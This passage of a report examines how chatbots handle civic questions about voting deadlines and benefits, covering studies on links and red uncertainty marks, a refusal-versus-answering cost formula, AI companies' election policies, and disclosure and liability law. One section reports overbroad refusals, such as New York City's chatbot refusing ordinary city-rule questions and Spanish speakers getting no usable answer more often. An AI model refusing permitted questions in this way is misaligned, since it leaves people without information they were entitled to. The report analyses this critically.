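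Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The links in this experiment were also better than many real ones, because they led to genuine, relevant pages with mostly accurate information.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it did not. The contradictions probably helped people reject the wrong answers, but the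 researchers did not assign them at random, and those three questions may have been easier.

A chatbot that shows its figures gives readers a chance to find such contradictions, as GPT-5.4's answer about the childcare subsidy did.

### Coloured marks on doubtful numbers

The largest benefit from a targeted cue appeared in an experiment about buying cars. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The two groups did about equally well on four routine comparisons. In the fifth, the AI tool often got a Toyota's cargo space wrong because it gave the figure with the rear seats up. On that comparison, 93% of the search users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI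 users. The two groups nevertheless rated their tools as equally reliable.

In the second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI tool. For some of them, the tool marked a number in red when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the comparison where the tool tended to err, 26% of people chose correctly without marks, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the remaining numbers were also marked in green. On the routine comparisons, where the tool's answers were right, the marks made little difference to accuracy.

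The marks worked mainly because they prompted people to ask again. In this experiment, a second question usually produced the right answer because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake, and a reader could take the repetition as confirmation.

Bo's participants also saw marks based on the model's probabilities but benefited less. They could not ask follow-up questions, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up, so even if a mark made them distrust the advice, they had no way to find better advice. For a doubtful filing deadline, a red mark with a link to the right official page would probably be more useful than a red mark alone.

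### What a targeted cue has to know

To mark false answers, a chatbot needs some way to tell which answers are likely to be false. If a mark lowers readers' trust in right and wrong answers equally, marking helps on balance only when more than half of the marked answers are wrong.

Picking out the wrong answers is difficult when most answers are right. In tests by Steyvers and colleagues, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, models gave the right answer a higher probability in 75–78% of pairs. Suppose a developer has a signal that ranks the right answer higher in 77% of pairs, and a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The table shows what happens if the developer marks many answers or only the most doubtful ones, assuming that the signal follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers.

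| Share of wrong answers the developer wants to catch | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked | Share of marked answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | about 270 | 21% |
| 20% | 20 | about 27 | 43% |
| 10% | 10 | about 9 | 53% |

Only the strictest setting meets the rule, and it misses 90 of the 100 errors. A better signal would help, and so would readers who check marked answers instead of rejecting them. If checking takes a minute and a wrong answer could keep someone from voting, marking 270 right answers to catch 70 wrong ones may be worthwhile. But readers who check several marked answers in a row and find nothing wrong will probably stop checking.

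Spatharioti and colleagues warn that a model's word probabilities are an imperfect guide to errors. They had to use an older model for their second experiment because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities for GPT-3.5. A low probability can also be harmless. For example, a model may split its probability between "closes" and "ends" while giving a high probability to a single date.

The opposite problem is worse for civic questions. When a model retrieves an outdated page, it can give the old deadline a high probability because the deadline appears in the text. A widely repeated legend can also get a high probability. In ISD's audit, five of six models gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature, and a mark based on word probabilities might well have missed the error. For rules that change, it might be better to show the source's date and warn readers if the law has changed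 since then. Someone would have to track those changes, as election offices already do for their own websites.

For history, a useful cue would show which parts of an answer the evidence supports. An archive's chatbot, for example, could mark which statements it found in a document and which the model added. These suggestions remain untested, since none of the experiments described here examined cues on voting rules, benefits or archival records.

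### Declining, linking and asking where the reader lives

Instead of warning readers about a doubtful answer, a chatbot can decline to give one. This prevents harm from a false answer, but it also withholds the right answers that the chatbot would have given. If a refusal leaves readers no better or worse off, answering is worthwhile as long as:

harm of a wrong answer ÷ benefit of a right answer < *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

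When half of the answers are wrong, the right side equals 1, so a chatbot should decline whenever a mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good. In the October 2026 audit of voting answers, 5.9% could have misled a voter. At that rate, answering is worthwhile unless a misleading answer hurts about 16 times as much as a good answer helps. A misleading answer probably doesn't do that much harm to someone asking when polls open, but it might to someone who would otherwise have called the county about a rejected ballot.

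Between NewsGuard's audits of August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots went from refusing 31% of questions to refusing none, and the rate at which they repeated false claims rose by 17 percentage points. If they handled all other questions as well as before, they got wrong about 55% of the questions they would previously have refused. The two audits tested different false claims, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the chatbots had been refusing the harder questions.

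Sending the reader to an official page avoids some of the drawbacks of refusing to answer. Isabel Linzer, who studies elections policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told CyberScoop that companies help voters most by linking them directly to key sources, such as the site where they can register. Her argument is strong for registration deadlines, because the official site has the current rule and the reader may need to use the site anyway.

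A link underneath a complete answer is a weaker safeguard. Most of Kim's participants never opened one, and someone who has just read a deadline has little reason to look it up again. Showing only the link forces the reader to visit the official page, but this takes longer. In Spatharioti's first experiment, people using an ordinary search engine took 3.4 minutes per comparison, and those using the AI tool took 1.6. The search users were much more accurate on the Toyota comparison, the only difficult one, and about as accurate on the others. If just 6% of the comparisons had been as difficult as that one, the two groups would have been equally accurate overall, and with a larger share the search users would have been more accurate.

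As a compromise, the chatbot could quote the official page and give its date and a link. The reader would get an immediate answer, and the chatbot would have less chance to misstate the rule. This would not help when the page is out of date or the chatbot has picked the wrong page.

A chatbot can also ask where the reader lives before answering. Michigan and Pennsylvania have different voter registration deadlines, so a general reply about "most states" could mislead readers in both. Knowing the state is enough to give the right deadline, but finding a polling place may require a full address. People might reasonably hesitate to type that into a commercial product, so a link to the state's lookup tool is better.

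Knowing the voter's location would prevent only some errors. ISD's questions were already specific to a state, and 29% of the English answers still fell short. For some questions, such as the Ohio one about a missed address change, the chatbot would have done better to ask about the voter's circumstances.

### From refusing election questions to answering them

In December 2023, ahead of the 2024 US election, Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot, then called Bard, would answer. OpenAI took a narrower approach, saying in January 2024 that ChatGPT would send people who asked about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by the national association of the state officials who oversee elections.

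*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more questions about the midterms. But in February, Google's search summaries had switched to showing only links for election questions, though CyberScoop notes that this happened in the browser's incognito mode, which hides a user's history. Claude's app still showed a banner directing voters to TurboVote while the chatbot answered their questions.

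Refusing to answer election questions made sense in early 2024, when expert testers judged about half of the answers from five models inaccurate. A company had little to gain from answering and could have sent voters to the wrong place. Voters also won't mistake a refusal for an answer, so they know they still have to find one.

One argument for letting chatbots answer election questions is that their accuracy has improved. Another is that only some voters will go to the official site after a refusal, while others will try a chatbot with fewer safeguards, ask a friend or drop the matter. Refusals also tend to be crude, because the software must first identify which questions are about elections. New York City's chatbot refused to answer business owners' questions about ordinary city rules. In the October 2026 audit, Spanish speakers got no usable answer about twice as often as English speakers,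 a poor result for a policy meant to protect voters.

The two policies suit different questions, so companies do not need a single policy for everything about elections. A chatbot can safely explain what a provisional ballot is, since the general idea rarely changes, and it can summarize what candidates have said. For a deadline, an identification rule or anything a court has recently changed, the official page should come first.

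### What disclosure laws require

Laws on chatbots mostly require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited bots from misleading people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. A chatbot that gives the wrong voter registration deadline can still comply with both rules.

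Some laws require accuracy, but only in particular situations. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. A general chatbot that explains benefit rules to the public would not normally be in that class. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so it could cover a false statement about a living official but not a wrong filing fee.

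Ordinary liability law can also apply. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate the customer its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. That customer had a contract with the airline, a receipt and a measurable loss. A voter who stayed at home because of a false deadline would find it much harder to prove what the chatbot had said and what harm it had caused.
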